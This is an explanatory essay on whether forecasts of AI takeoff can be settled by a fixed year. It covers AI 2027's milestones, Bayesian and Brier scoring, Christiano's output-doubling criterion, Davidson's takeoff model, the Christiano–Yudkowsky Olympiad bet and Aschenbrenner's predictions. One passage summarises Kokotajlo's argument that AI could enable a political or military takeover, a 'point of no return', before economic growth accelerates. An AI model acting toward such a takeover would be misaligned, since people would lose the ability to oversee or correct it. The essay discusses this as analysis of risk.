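# Whether a Forecast of AI Takeoff Can Be Confirmed or Refuted by a Fixed Year

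## What a takeoff forecast claims and what could settle it

In discussions of artificial intelligence (AI), takeoff means a period in which AI progress becomes much faster than before. The best-known argument for expecting one comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, who reasoned in 1965 that a machine able to surpass people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, and so could build a machine better than itself. Good called the outcome an "intelligence explosion" (quoted in Salvaggio, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026). Writers now use the phrase for any takeoff driven by AI systems improving AI, with each advance speeding up the next. Few of them think it requires a machine that surpasses people at everything. AI that could do the work of an AI company's programmers and researchers might be enough. METR, an independent organisation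 that tests what AI systems can do, mentions economic models in which such automation compresses many years of progress into months (*Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, 2025).

Some forecasts of AI takeoff give a year. The best-known is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then AI research during 2027. A takeoff has a start, a length and an end, so whether such a forecast can be confirmed or refuted by a fixed year depends on which of these it predicts.

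### Start, length and end

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), who both co-wrote the 2027 scenario, date the start and end of takeoff in *Takeoff Forecast*. They assume that it starts in March 2027 with the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that does the coding side of AI research as well as the best human coder, but faster and cheaply enough to run in many copies. It ends with the arrival of superintelligence, AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. They thought superintelligence was as likely as not to arrive by April 2028, their median date, which would make the takeoff about a year long. Their 80% interval for the end runs from June 2027 to some time after 2100, so a takeoff that began in March 2027 might last three months or more than seventy years.

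A timeline forecasts when a milestone will arrive, and takeoff speed is the time between milestones. A forecaster can be right about one and badly wrong about the other. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) reports that early in 2026 Kokotajlo expected full automation of coding in 2029, followed by a takeoff to superintelligence of about one year. Lifland expected full automation of coding in the early 2030s and a takeoff of about two years. The spread around such medians is wide. In the *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025), a simulation of AI progress, some runs go from automated research to superintelligence within months, while in others the acceleration fades until more computing power becomes available.

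The same evidence can also bear more strongly on one than the other. In November 2026, METR reported that AI was speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) took this as a strong reason to expect full automation of AI research sooner, but only a moderate reason to expect an intelligence explosion afterwards, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still prevent the acceleration from sustaining itself.

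### The milestones

Forecasters therefore divide takeoff into a series of milestones. The AI Futures Project's current series begins with the Automated Coder, which has less demanding speed and cost requirements than the earlier superhuman coder milestone.

| Milestone | Meaning | Test in the AI Futures Model | What an observer would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | A leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | On 5% of the company's computing power, AI alone matches the output of the human coders working without AI | Inside the company, engineers whose own coding no longer matters. Outside, perhaps faster releases |
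| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI | On 1% of the computing power, AI chooses and interprets experiments as well as a staff made up entirely of top researchers | Inside, research that goes no better when people step in. Outside, capability scores that climb faster |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, AI could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States | AI that customers can try on their own expert work |
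| Superintelligence (ASI) | AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | The same 95% of jobs, with AI twice as far above the best human as the best human is above the median professional | Work in many fields that no expert can equal |

In the model, the step from AC to SAR depends on "research taste", which is skill at setting directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. The model forecasts that AI will automate coding first.

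A resolution criterion is the stated observation that decides whether a forecast came true. AC and SAR are awkward resolution criteria because both depend on what a company would prefer in a choice it will probably never face, and the company holds the evidence about that preference. METR had unusual access to Anthropic for its assessment, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The public could well learn of a takeoff's first stage some time after it began.

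TED-AI would be easier to observe, but what AI can do may differ greatly from what employers use it for. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, cites a survey of AI researchers whose median year for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047. Their median for the full automation of labour was 2116. If a forecast of "human-level AI" names neither criterion, people could disagree by decades about when it came true. Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 was less ambiguous, but in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, an outside analyst still had to infer what such AI would be able to automate before the prediction could be checked.

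Some forecasts also depend on conditions. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which the AI Futures Project published in August, states that its forecasts hold only if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, likewise forecast a SAR in 2027 if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown, and in the same post they urge the industry to pause. If companies took that advice, 2027 could end without a takeoff, and the forecast would be neither right nor wrong because its condition had not been met.

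### How much faster

"Much faster" needs a unit, and the usual one is effective compute, which is the computing power used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency gains from better algorithms. If a company trains a new model with ten times the computing power, using methods that need only a third as much for the same result, its effective compute has grown thirtyfold. But as the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* points out, effective compute is undefined until someone picks a metric that determines when two models are equally capable. The update now displays the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. It assumes that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of ECI points.

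"Acceleration" can mean two things. Labour uplift is how many times faster researchers or engineers do their own work because of AI. The pace of progress is how fast AI capabilities as a whole improve relative to an earlier period, and it rises much less than labour uplift. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the difference for a company whose pace of progress has doubled.

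AI progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute. *AI 2027* attributed about half of it to algorithms. At that share, if training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, since ½ + 3 × ½ = 2. If the algorithms' share is two thirds, they need to improve only 2.5 times as fast. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and how much of it comes from AI.

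Labour, in turn, is only part of what produces better algorithms, because researchers have to test their ideas and the tests use computing power. A simple model of this is

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ (labour)^a × (experiment compute)^(1−a).

If both inputs matter equally, a is 0.5, and with experiment compute held fixed, the labour uplift has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, which gives 4 to 9. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a version by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which a is 0.55, which lowers the range to roughly 3.5 to 7.4. Cotra adds that ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so the uplift has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Her very uncertain guess is that a company several months into a doubled pace would need an uplift of about 10.

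The gap is wider for coding alone. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that a superhuman coder would speed up coding about a hundredfold but algorithmic progress only fivefold, because people would still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next. So a survey in which engineers report working twice as fast is no evidence that the pace of progress has doubled. For progress to go 1.7 times as fast, staff would have to be far more than 1.7 times as productive.

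Fast progress may not last, either. *AI 2027* gives the example of a model whose training cost halves every year. If research suddenly went a hundred times faster, the cost would halve every 3.65 days, but progress would plateau within a few weeks, after perhaps five to ten halvings, because of diminishing returns and hard limits.

### Three kinds of dated claim

"Takeoff will begin in 2027" is an unqualified prediction, and it is false if takeoff does not begin that year. "There is a 40% chance that takeoff will begin in 2027" states a probability. "2027 is the most likely year" compares 2027 with each other year, and it can be reasonable even if the forecaster thinks takeoff will probably not begin then.

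In a hypothetical forecast, takeoff has a 10% chance of beginning in 2026, 18% in 2027, 14% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, which leaves 48% for later years or never. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the running total first passes 50%. If 2026 and 2027 pass without a takeoff, the forecast has not been refuted, because the forecaster gave that outcome a 72% chance. But the remaining probabilities have to be rescaled to add up to 100%, which moves the median to 2030 or later even if there is no other news.

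When *AI 2027* was published in April 2025, 2027 was the most likely year in the forecasts behind it, but the medians were later. Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, gives Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion as 2028 in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, and suggests reading the whole as an "80th percentile fast scenario". Lifland's median for AI at the TED-AI level was 2031. Newspapers later compared the old most likely year with a new median and reported the difference as a delay. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) rejects that comparison. Kokotajlo's median had slipped from 2028 to the end of 2030, which is a smaller change than counting from 2027 would suggest.

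Headlines can also make a probabilistic forecast look like a definite prediction. The full title of the November 2026 update says the intelligence explosion looks like happening in 2027 "after all", while the text calls a SAR in 2027 likely and gives TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. What happens by the end of 2027 could falsify the title, but it could only be used to score the probabilities in the text.

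The usual score for a probability forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A 40% forecast scores 0.6² = 0.36 if the event occurs and 0.4² = 0.16 if it does not, while a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. A flat statement that the event will occur amounts to a 100% forecast, so it scores 0 if right and 1 if wrong. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe, because someone who believes the chance is q and announces p can expect a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p equals q.

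One such score is weak evidence of who understood the world better. If the predicted event doesn't happen in 2027, a forecaster who said 10% gets 0.01 and beats the one who said 40%, though both thought it probably wouldn't happen. Judging forecasters takes many resolved forecasts, enough to check whether events they called 40% likely happened about 40% of the time. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of them among the field's main weaknesses. Forecasters also change their minds, so a score applies only to the forecast made on a particular day. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that in the first three months of 2026 Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

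### Evidence before the event

A claim about 2027 can't be checked directly at the end of 2026, so anyone judging it then has to rely on leading indicators, which are early measurable signs that are more likely if takeoff is coming than if it is not. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project listed the indicators it would follow, including company revenues, the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, and studies of AI's effect on researchers' productivity. It still guessed that it would be difficult to be highly confident either way by the end of the year.

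Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how hard it is. The rule is simplest in odds, where a probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p):

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the indicator if takeoff is coming, divided by the probability of seeing it if takeoff is not coming. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 40% probability that takeoff is coming, which is odds of 0.67, and the indicator has a 0.7 chance of appearing if takeoff is coming and a 0.4 chance if it is not. If it appears, the ratio is 1.75, the new odds are 1.17, and the probability rises to about 54%. If it does not appear, the ratio is 0.3/0.6, or 0.5, and the probability drops to 25%. Both results are informative, but a probability of 54% or 25% is far from settling whether takeoff is coming.

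Raising the forecast to 95% from the same starting probability means raising the odds from 0.67 to 19, which requires a likelihood ratio of about 28. An indicator with a 70% chance of appearing before a takeoff would provide that ratio if it had about a 2.5% chance of appearing otherwise. Lowering the forecast to 5% requires a ratio of about 1 to 13.

Several weak indicators could together provide as much evidence as a strong one, and six with a ratio of 1.75 each would just suffice. But their ratios can be multiplied only if each indicator adds information that the others do not contain, and measures of AI progress tend to move together. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* examines four measures of capability and finds strong evidence of acceleration in three. All three apparently accelerated because of the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before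 they answer. Counting them as three separate signs of takeoff would be a mistake, and such an advance can happen without a takeoff.

The likelihoods are judgements too. Someone who thinks the indicator in the example had a 0.6 rather than a 0.4 chance of appearing without a takeoff ends at 44% instead of 54% after seeing the same data. To settle a forecast of takeoff by a named year, people would need to observe something by the deadline that was so much more likely under one answer than under the other that even those who began far apart should now agree.

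## Two tests from the dispute over slow and fast takeoff: world output and a mathematics bet

Years before *AI 2027*, two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, looked for observations that would settle their dispute about takeoff. Christiano expected AI to speed up the world economy for several years before anyone built a system far beyond human ability. Yudkowsky expected a much more abrupt change, with little sign in the economy beforehand. Christiano proposed to test the two views by how quickly world output doubles, and the two men later bet on how soon AI would win a gold medal in a mathematics competition for students.

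### Doubling in four years or in one

The philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasted decades or centuries and fast if it lasted minutes to days, but the research project AI Impacts points out that writers' criteria for deciding that a takeoff had happened were generally ambiguous. Christiano's 2018 criterion uses world output, the total value of the goods and services the world produces in a year. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over a four-year interval that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. It is fast if the one-year doubling comes first. If the intervals could overlap, every takeoff would count as slow, because a year in which output doubles is itself part of a longer period in which output doubles.

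World output doubles in four years if it grows about 19% a year (1.19⁴ ≈ 2), and in one year if it grows 100%. In October 2026 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) projected world growth of 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027, according to the Times of Oman's *IMF projects global economic growth of 3.1% in 2026* (2026). At 3.1% a year, output takes about 23 years to double. Even a "slow" takeoff would therefore require four years of growth at about six times the rate projected for 2026.

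Nobody can apply the criterion until one of the two doublings has happened. Suppose world output grows by 3%, 4%, 6% and 15% in four successive years. Takeoff could still turn out to be fast or slow. If output doubles in the fifth year, takeoff was fast, because output had grown by only 31% over the previous four years. If output instead grows by 25% in the fifth year and 40% in the sixth, takeoff was slow, because output more than doubled between the start of the third year and the end of the sixth.

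A single year's figures can still rule out some doublings. If growth in 2027 is 3.4%, output will not have doubled that year, and no four-year doubling will have ended then. Output could double over a later four-year period that includes 2027, but growth in the other three years would have to average about 25%. If growth in 2026 and 2027 matches the IMF's projections, output could still double over the four years to the end of 2029, provided it grew by about 37% in each of the last two.

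If takeoff means AI taking over AI research, ordinary growth in 2027 would be almost no evidence about whether it had begun that year. A company could automate its own research without any visible effect on world output for some time, so growth of 3.4% is nearly as likely with a takeoff under way as without one. AI already affects the growth figures, but partly through spending on chips and equipment. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026) describes AI-driven demand as helping countries in the technology supply chain and war as hurting energy importers. A difference of half a percentage point in world growth could therefore come from chip orders or oil prices, regardless of what AI can do.

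Small differences can also determine whether a takeoff counts as slow or fast. The post *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* suggests that AI might hardly show up in world output until it was about to transform everything. Christiano replied with a simple model in which AI is a perfect substitute for people, so total output is human output plus AI output. If AI output triples every year, total output first doubles within a year when AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much, since (1 + 3)/(1 + 1) = 2. Four years before AI matched human output, it produced only 1/81 as much, so total output rose from about 1.01 to 2 over those four years. With a little growth in human output as well, that is a four-year doubling completed before the one-year doubling begins, so the takeoff is slow.

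If AI output quadruples every year, the first one-year doubling of total output comes earlier, when AI goes from half of human output to twice as much. Over the preceding four years, the total has risen by only about half, plus any growth in human output, so takeoff counts as fast. Christiano thought AI output was growing more than threefold a year, but he expected other factors to slow takeoff, such as the need for people and AI to work together and the time it takes to build computers. He raised his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 40–50%, but put nearly all of it on cases close to the boundary. Someone who learned only that takeoff had been "fast" would therefore know rather little about how abrupt it had been.

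Christiano thought the biggest question was how much revenue AI would bring in before it became transformative. If revenue reached tens of trillions of dollars, a slow takeoff was very likely. If it reached only tens or hundreds of billions, the answer would depend heavily on how people valued speculative investments in AI. Outsiders can follow revenue from year to year without waiting for world output to double.

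### Whether output would move in time

In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, argues that forecasters should care most about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. He thinks this may happen before growth in gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of output, starts to accelerate. More capable AI would cause both, but they might require different capabilities and follow them after different delays. Anyone who expects them to arrive together has to explain why.

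In several of Kokotajlo's scenarios, the point of no return comes before the world economy accelerates. That acceleration would require companies to design new products, build factories and displace established competitors, which could take years. A political or military takeover might be quicker, as when Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. AI has to be cheaper than people before it can replace workers across the economy, but a political faction might pay a million dollars a day to run one very capable adviser. Rival superpowers might also keep their best AI off the market, in which case it would add little to output.

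Kokotajlo cites European colonialism as a historical precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, but growth in world output did not accelerate markedly until around 1850. Christiano had compared slow takeoff to the Industrial Revolution running 10 to 100 times faster, and Kokotajlo inferred that the equivalent of the conquests would come before the acceleration in growth.

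In the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, a reader disputed the history. The reader said the United Kingdom's population grew by about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, already fast by earlier standards, and by 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700, so the acceleration was well under way by the time European dominance was secure. Kokotajlo replied that world output figures show a clear break only around 1700, but by the end of the exchange he gave the precedent less weight.

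The same reader proposed a modern version of this timing and found it plausible. Output in the United States might double in 15 years and then again in seven, and the cautious observer Kokotajlo had imagined would recognise a new era only at the end of those seven years. So even someone who thinks growth starts early can accept that people would recognise it late.

Christiano's own reply, as Kokotajlo reports it, is that companies can bring out AI products much faster than earlier technologies. They could therefore put a new system to work, and speed up the economy with it, in the months or years before anyone built a substantially better one. Kokotajlo found the point helpful but did not change position.

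Neither side can point to a past AI takeoff to show which comes first. But growth might lag, and that possibility is enough to make low growth in a named year weak evidence against a forecast of takeoff in that year. Steam engines, electric motors and computers all required costly reorganisation before they did much for productivity, and AI would have to be unlike them to raise world growth in the same year that it automated AI research. Low growth in 2027 would count heavily only against a forecaster who had predicted high growth that year.

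Kokotajlo would define a slow takeoff by conditions in the period before the point of no return. Takeoff is slower to the extent that smaller failures give warning, AI systems differ from one another, people are widely alarmed, several projects are competitive, and the world is already changing fast and strangely. Kokotajlo concedes that this definition lacks precise resolution criteria but prefers it because it describes what people care about. Two observers could therefore disagree about whether those conditions held in the same year, a problem Christiano's criterion was meant to avoid.

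### From 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them

Tom Davidson also decided against using output as the main measure. In a report on takeoff speeds for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Davidson considered counting the years it takes for annual output growth to rise from 5% to 30%. Those dates would be easy to establish, but bottlenecks might hold output back while AI capabilities grew explosively. Davidson instead defined takeoff as the period from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could readily automate all of them.

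In this definition, a cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the brain does, which includes a plumber's planning of a repair but not the physical labour. Each task has a weight equal to its economic value in 2020. AI could "readily" perform a task if organisations would profit from making the necessary changes to their work and could make those changes within a year if they prioritised them. To "automate" a task also requires enough computing power to run AI in place of everyone who does it.

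The 20% point is worth about $10 trillion a year, since world output was about $100 trillion and roughly half of it went to labour. Davidson calls the choice of 20% fairly arbitrary. A starting point of 5% might reflect a single success such as driverless vehicles, and by 50% AI might already have transformed the economy.

Davidson estimates the length of takeoff by dividing a distance by a speed. The distance is how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks than AI that can do a fifth of them. Davidson's best guess is 10,000 times as much, but anything from ten times to a hundred million times seemed plausible. The speed is how fast effective compute for the largest training run grows. If it grows about threefold a year, which human investment alone might achieve, takeoff lasts about eight years. In a fuller simulation, AI does part of the research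 and raises output, which pays for more research, and takeoff lasts about five years. Davidson then ran the simulation many times with different assumptions and got a median of about three years.

| Chance that takeoff takes no longer than this | Simulation, whole economy | Davidson's own estimate, whole economy | Davidson's own estimate, AI software and hardware research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 years | 0.3 years | 1 year |
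| 20% | 1.2 years | 0.8 years | 2 years |
| 50% | 2.9 years | 3 years | 5 years |
| 80% | 7.6 years | 10 years | 12 years |
| 90% | 12.5 years | 20 years | 25 years |

Davidson's own estimates, which he described as still very much in flux, are more spread out than the simulation's because he allowed for sudden jumps in capability and for delays that the simulation leaves out. The last column counts from when AI could automate 20% of the tasks in AI research. Davidson expects this to happen before AI could automate 20% of tasks in the whole economy, because AI research may be easier to automate, so the periods in that column are longer. The two columns could describe the same events, so a forecaster who says that takeoff will last three years has to say which tasks are being counted.

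Probably no one could observe the 20% point as it passed, because the milestone depends on what organisations could do within a year if they tried hard, and most will not try that hard. Davidson acknowledges that the share is hard to measure in practice and that new tasks keep appearing in the economy. Revenue offers indirect evidence. At the time of the report, estimates of the AI market ranged from $10 billion to $100 billion a year. Automating 1% of cognitive tasks would have been worth about $500 billion, so Davidson concluded that AI could not yet readily automate even that much.

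The inference works only if businesses have adopted most of what AI could readily do for them. If adoption is slow, revenue of $500 billion is compatible with AI that could readily automate far more than 1% of tasks. Revenue approaching $10 trillion would show that AI had reached the 20% point, but it might have done so some years earlier. In principle, researchers could draw a random sample of tasks, pay organisations to automate them, and count the successes after a year. But Davidson gives a 10% chance that the whole takeoff lasts less than four months, in which case the takeoff would end before the test did.

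### Growth forecasts that differ by a factor of a hundred

Economists who try to predict output from AI capabilities get very different answers. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, contrast the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add less than 2% to US output over ten years, with others who think world output could plausibly grow by more than 30% a year. Epoch AI built the model described in *GATE* (2025) partly to help the two sides talk to each other. In the model, investment pays for effective compute, which lets AI automate more tasks. Automation raises output, and some of the extra output is reinvested in AI.

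On the model's default settings, world output grows by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. Growth exceeds 20% once AI can do 30% of economically useful tasks. The developers then added investors who are unsure how much AI will be able to automate, companies that underinvest in research because others share the benefits, and displaced workers who cannot move to other tasks. With these additions, growth was still 12% when AI could do 40% of tasks. The model has no explicit delay for businesses to adopt new technology, and it does not represent the robots needed for manual work. It also leaves out productivity growth unrelated to AI, and including that would raise the growth figures.

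World growth figures for 2027 will do little to narrow this range. Acemoglu's estimate comes to less than 0.2 percentage points a year, and the IMF moved its projection of world growth in 2026 by half that amount between July and October. Nobody could detect so small an effect in one year's figures. Growth of 23% would be unmistakable, but growth of 3.4% would refute only a forecast that the model's developers never believed.

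### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky also wanted a question they could settle sooner. They chose one about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest in which pre-university students attempt six very hard problems. About 8% of contestants win gold. In November 2021 the two discussed how likely AI was to win gold by 2025.

Christiano's post *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* records how he and Yudkowsky set the probabilities for their bet, which was for credit as a forecaster. Christiano first gave 4% to AI solving the hardest problem in any contest from 2022 to 2025, and then "maybe" 8% to a gold medal. Yudkowsky gave at least 16% to AI being able to do this by the end of 2025, without the public release before the contest that an existing challenge required. Christiano wrote these up as below 8% and above 16%, invited Yudkowsky to revise, and later treated Yudkowsky's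 figure as exactly 16%.

AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. On July 19 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42. Three former medallists had graded each proof and agreed on the scores, according to the statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Two days later *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reported the same score for a Google DeepMind model, graded by the contest's own coordinators. The model worked in ordinary language and within the 4.5-hour limit. A year earlier Google DeepMind's systems had reached only the silver-medal standard, and they had needed experts to translate the problems into formal languages and two to three days of computation. A prediction market on the question resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed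 the result, according to a comment under the original post.

The likelihood ratio is 0.16/0.08, or 2. By Bayes' rule, an observer who had trusted the two men equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano, who had agreed in advance to concede this "1 bit" of credit. If no AI had won gold, the ratio in Christiano's favour would have been 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1, which is roughly an eighth of a bit. Raising a 40% forecast to 95% takes a ratio of about 28, so Yudkowsky would have to win five bets like this one in a row, on unrelated questions.

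Even a ratio of 2 probably overstates what the result showed about their views of AI. Neither man had worked on the problem much, and Christiano described the bet as comparing a few hours of his thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's. When a commenter suggested that observers should shift by about 5% instead of doubling their trust, Christiano largely agreed that doubling was unreasonable as advice to others. Luck also played a part, because four correct solutions are sometimes enough for gold, some years' problems suit computers better than others, and AI had four contests in which to try. Both men had also thought gold unlikely, and Yudkowsky won despite having put 84% on AI not winning it.

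Christiano had written that a gold medal would raise his probability of a hard (abrupt) takeoff from 30% to 50%, and his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. He expected to move somewhat less if AI won gold without being able to solve the hardest problems, and both systems had left one problem unsolved. These are substantial changes from one contest, but at 50% Christiano would have been undecided on the question he and Yudkowsky were arguing about.

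A gold medal had little bearing on the reasons behind the two positions. Christiano expected smooth progress in valuable fields where many companies compete to make each small improvement. Automated theorem proving had few investors and little economic importance, so a surprise there did not contradict him. It also could not test his preference for extrapolating trends, because there was almost no trend to extrapolate. By the time the result came in, one commenter had lost track of which models of AI had produced the disagreement.

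The two men disagreed far more about world output. In the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Yudkowsky listed a four-year doubling of the world economy "before the world ends" among the events that looked likelier on Christiano's view than on his own. Christiano was willing to bet on it, but Yudkowsky could win only once the end looked too close for four years of fast growth, for example if output grew by 50% in one year after growing by less than 10% the year before. Christiano disliked a bet that would not pay out until just before the end, and the two could not find a better question. The Olympiad bet was resolved more than five months before its deadline, but as evidence between their views it was worth a factor of two at most. A doubling of world output would settle their argument about the economy, but even on the fastest schedule it would come too late to help anyone judge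 in 2026 whether takeoff will begin in 2027.

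## Two forecasts of human-level AI by 2027: Aschenbrenner and Anthropic

People looking for signs of takeoff before world output changes can examine the inputs to AI development. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, did this in June 2024 and concluded that AI might be able to do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. Anthropic forecast AI at least that capable for late 2026 or early 2027. The company named hardly any intermediate milestones, so Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research tried to work out what they would have to be.

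### Counting factors of ten

In *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner calls it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 AI models will be able to do the job of an AI researcher or engineer, which is what he means by artificial general intelligence (AGI). He counts tenfold increases in the inputs to AI, looks at how much AI improved with the last few, and assumes that the next few will improve it as much.

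Aschenbrenner starts with two OpenAI language models, GPT-2 from 2019 and GPT-4 from 2023. Training GPT-4 took 3,000 to 10,000 times as much computing power as training GPT-2, or about 3.5 to 4 factors of ten. Better algorithms contributed one or two more, so effective compute, which counts both gains, grew by 4.5 to 6 factors of ten. He compares GPT-2's abilities to those of a preschooler and GPT-4's to those of a smart high-school student.

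Computing power and algorithmic efficiency had each been growing by about half an order of magnitude a year. Four more years at that rate would together add four orders of magnitude by the end of 2027. Aschenbrenner's best guess was five, within a range of three to six. Reaching five would require a training cluster costing $100 billion or more, which he considered plausible. He thought a cluster costing tens of billions was very likely.

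His third input is "unhobbling", the removal of handicaps that stop a model from using what it has learned. Models had improved at mathematics once people let them write out their reasoning. Aschenbrenner expected the next gain to come from longer thinking. In 2024 a model could usefully think for a few hundred tokens (fragments of words), which he equates to a few minutes of a person's work. Millions of tokens would equal months of work, an increase of four factors of ten. In the board game Hex, 1.2 factors of ten more thinking can replace one factor of ten in training compute. If language models behaved the same way, the longer thinking would be worth about three factors of ten in training compute, roughly the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

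A second jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 would take models from a smart high-school student to an expert with a PhD, and unhobbling would turn the chatbot into a colleague who can work alone for weeks. Aschenbrenner admitted that the comparison with schoolchildren was flawed and that his error bars were large. His main worry was that developers were running out of internet text to train on, and he saw "a very real chance" that progress would stall.

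The chapter also includes the unqualified claim "We are on course for AGI by 2027", while the claim in an addendum is only that the most likely year for AGI falls later this decade. If 2027 ends without AGI, the first claim will be false, though the addendum's could still be right.

In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner estimates that the computing power available in 2027 could run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers. They would have to share the same computing power for experiments, so he assumes that a millionfold increase in research effort speeds up algorithmic progress only tenfold. A decade of progress, or five orders of magnitude, would then take a year. In the simple model of research given earlier, his assumption corresponds to an exponent on labour of 1/6. With an exponent of 0.5, the same increase in effort would speed up progress a thousandfold, so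 his assumption is cautious if the formula holds over so wide a range.

Aschenbrenner takes one objection, from his friend James Bradbury, especially seriously. Tens of thousands of academics work on machine learning but contribute little to progress at the leading companies, which suggests that extra researchers achieve little without extra computing power. Aschenbrenner also describes a slower path, in which the last tenth of a researcher's job proves hard to automate. The tenfold acceleration then arrives by 2028 and superintelligence by the end of the decade. On that path, 2027 could pass without an intelligence explosion and he would still have been right about most of what he expected.

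### The scorecard after two years

In June 2026, *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (Edison, 2026) graded eight of the predictions in Aschenbrenner's essay. "On track" means the evidence so far fits the prediction, "open" means the evidence is mixed and the deadline is still ahead, and "pending" means it is too early for any evidence.

| Prediction | Verdict, June 2026 | What would change the verdict |
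|---|---|---|
| AI outpaces college graduates at knowledge work by 2025 or 2026 | On track | Wrong if, at the end of 2026, AI cannot finish most entry-level tasks without people cleaning up |
| Computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow by half a factor of ten a year | On track | Wrong if the next generation of models falls more than a factor of ten below the trend, or a major company gives up on scaling |
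| Investment accelerates towards $1 trillion | On track (exceeded) | None stated |
| Open-source models fade and the United States keeps a lasting lead | Wrong | Open again if open models fall more than about 18 months behind for two generations, or if they turn out to depend on copying that companies can block |
| AI does the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027 | Open | Wrong on 1 January 2028 if no AI has automated a "meaningful fraction" of AI research engineering |
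| The US government starts an AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | Open | None stated |
| An intelligence explosion happens in 2027–29 | Pending | None stated |
| Superintelligence gives a decisive advantage in the 2030s | Pending | None stated |

Edison did not grade any prediction as having come true. The one "wrong" verdict is based on Chinese open models being three to six months behind the best proprietary ones, and it matters more for Aschenbrenner's views on national security than for the date of AGI.

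The grades deserve only moderate weight because Edison had no data from inside the companies, left much of the research and drafting to Anthropic's model Claude, and took the verdict on computing power and algorithms from a year-old audit. Harris (2026) had reached similar conclusions in March in *How did Leopold do?*, also with Claude doing the analysis. Harris found the 2027 date unresolved but more credible than six months earlier, because AI had improved so much at software engineering.

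Some of the evidence has also changed since the two evaluations. Aschenbrenner expected AI revenue to reach $100 billion a year by mid-2026, and both evaluations found it well behind that pace. But OpenAI and Anthropic together reached that rate by July, according to the writer Benjamin Todd's review of forecasts, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

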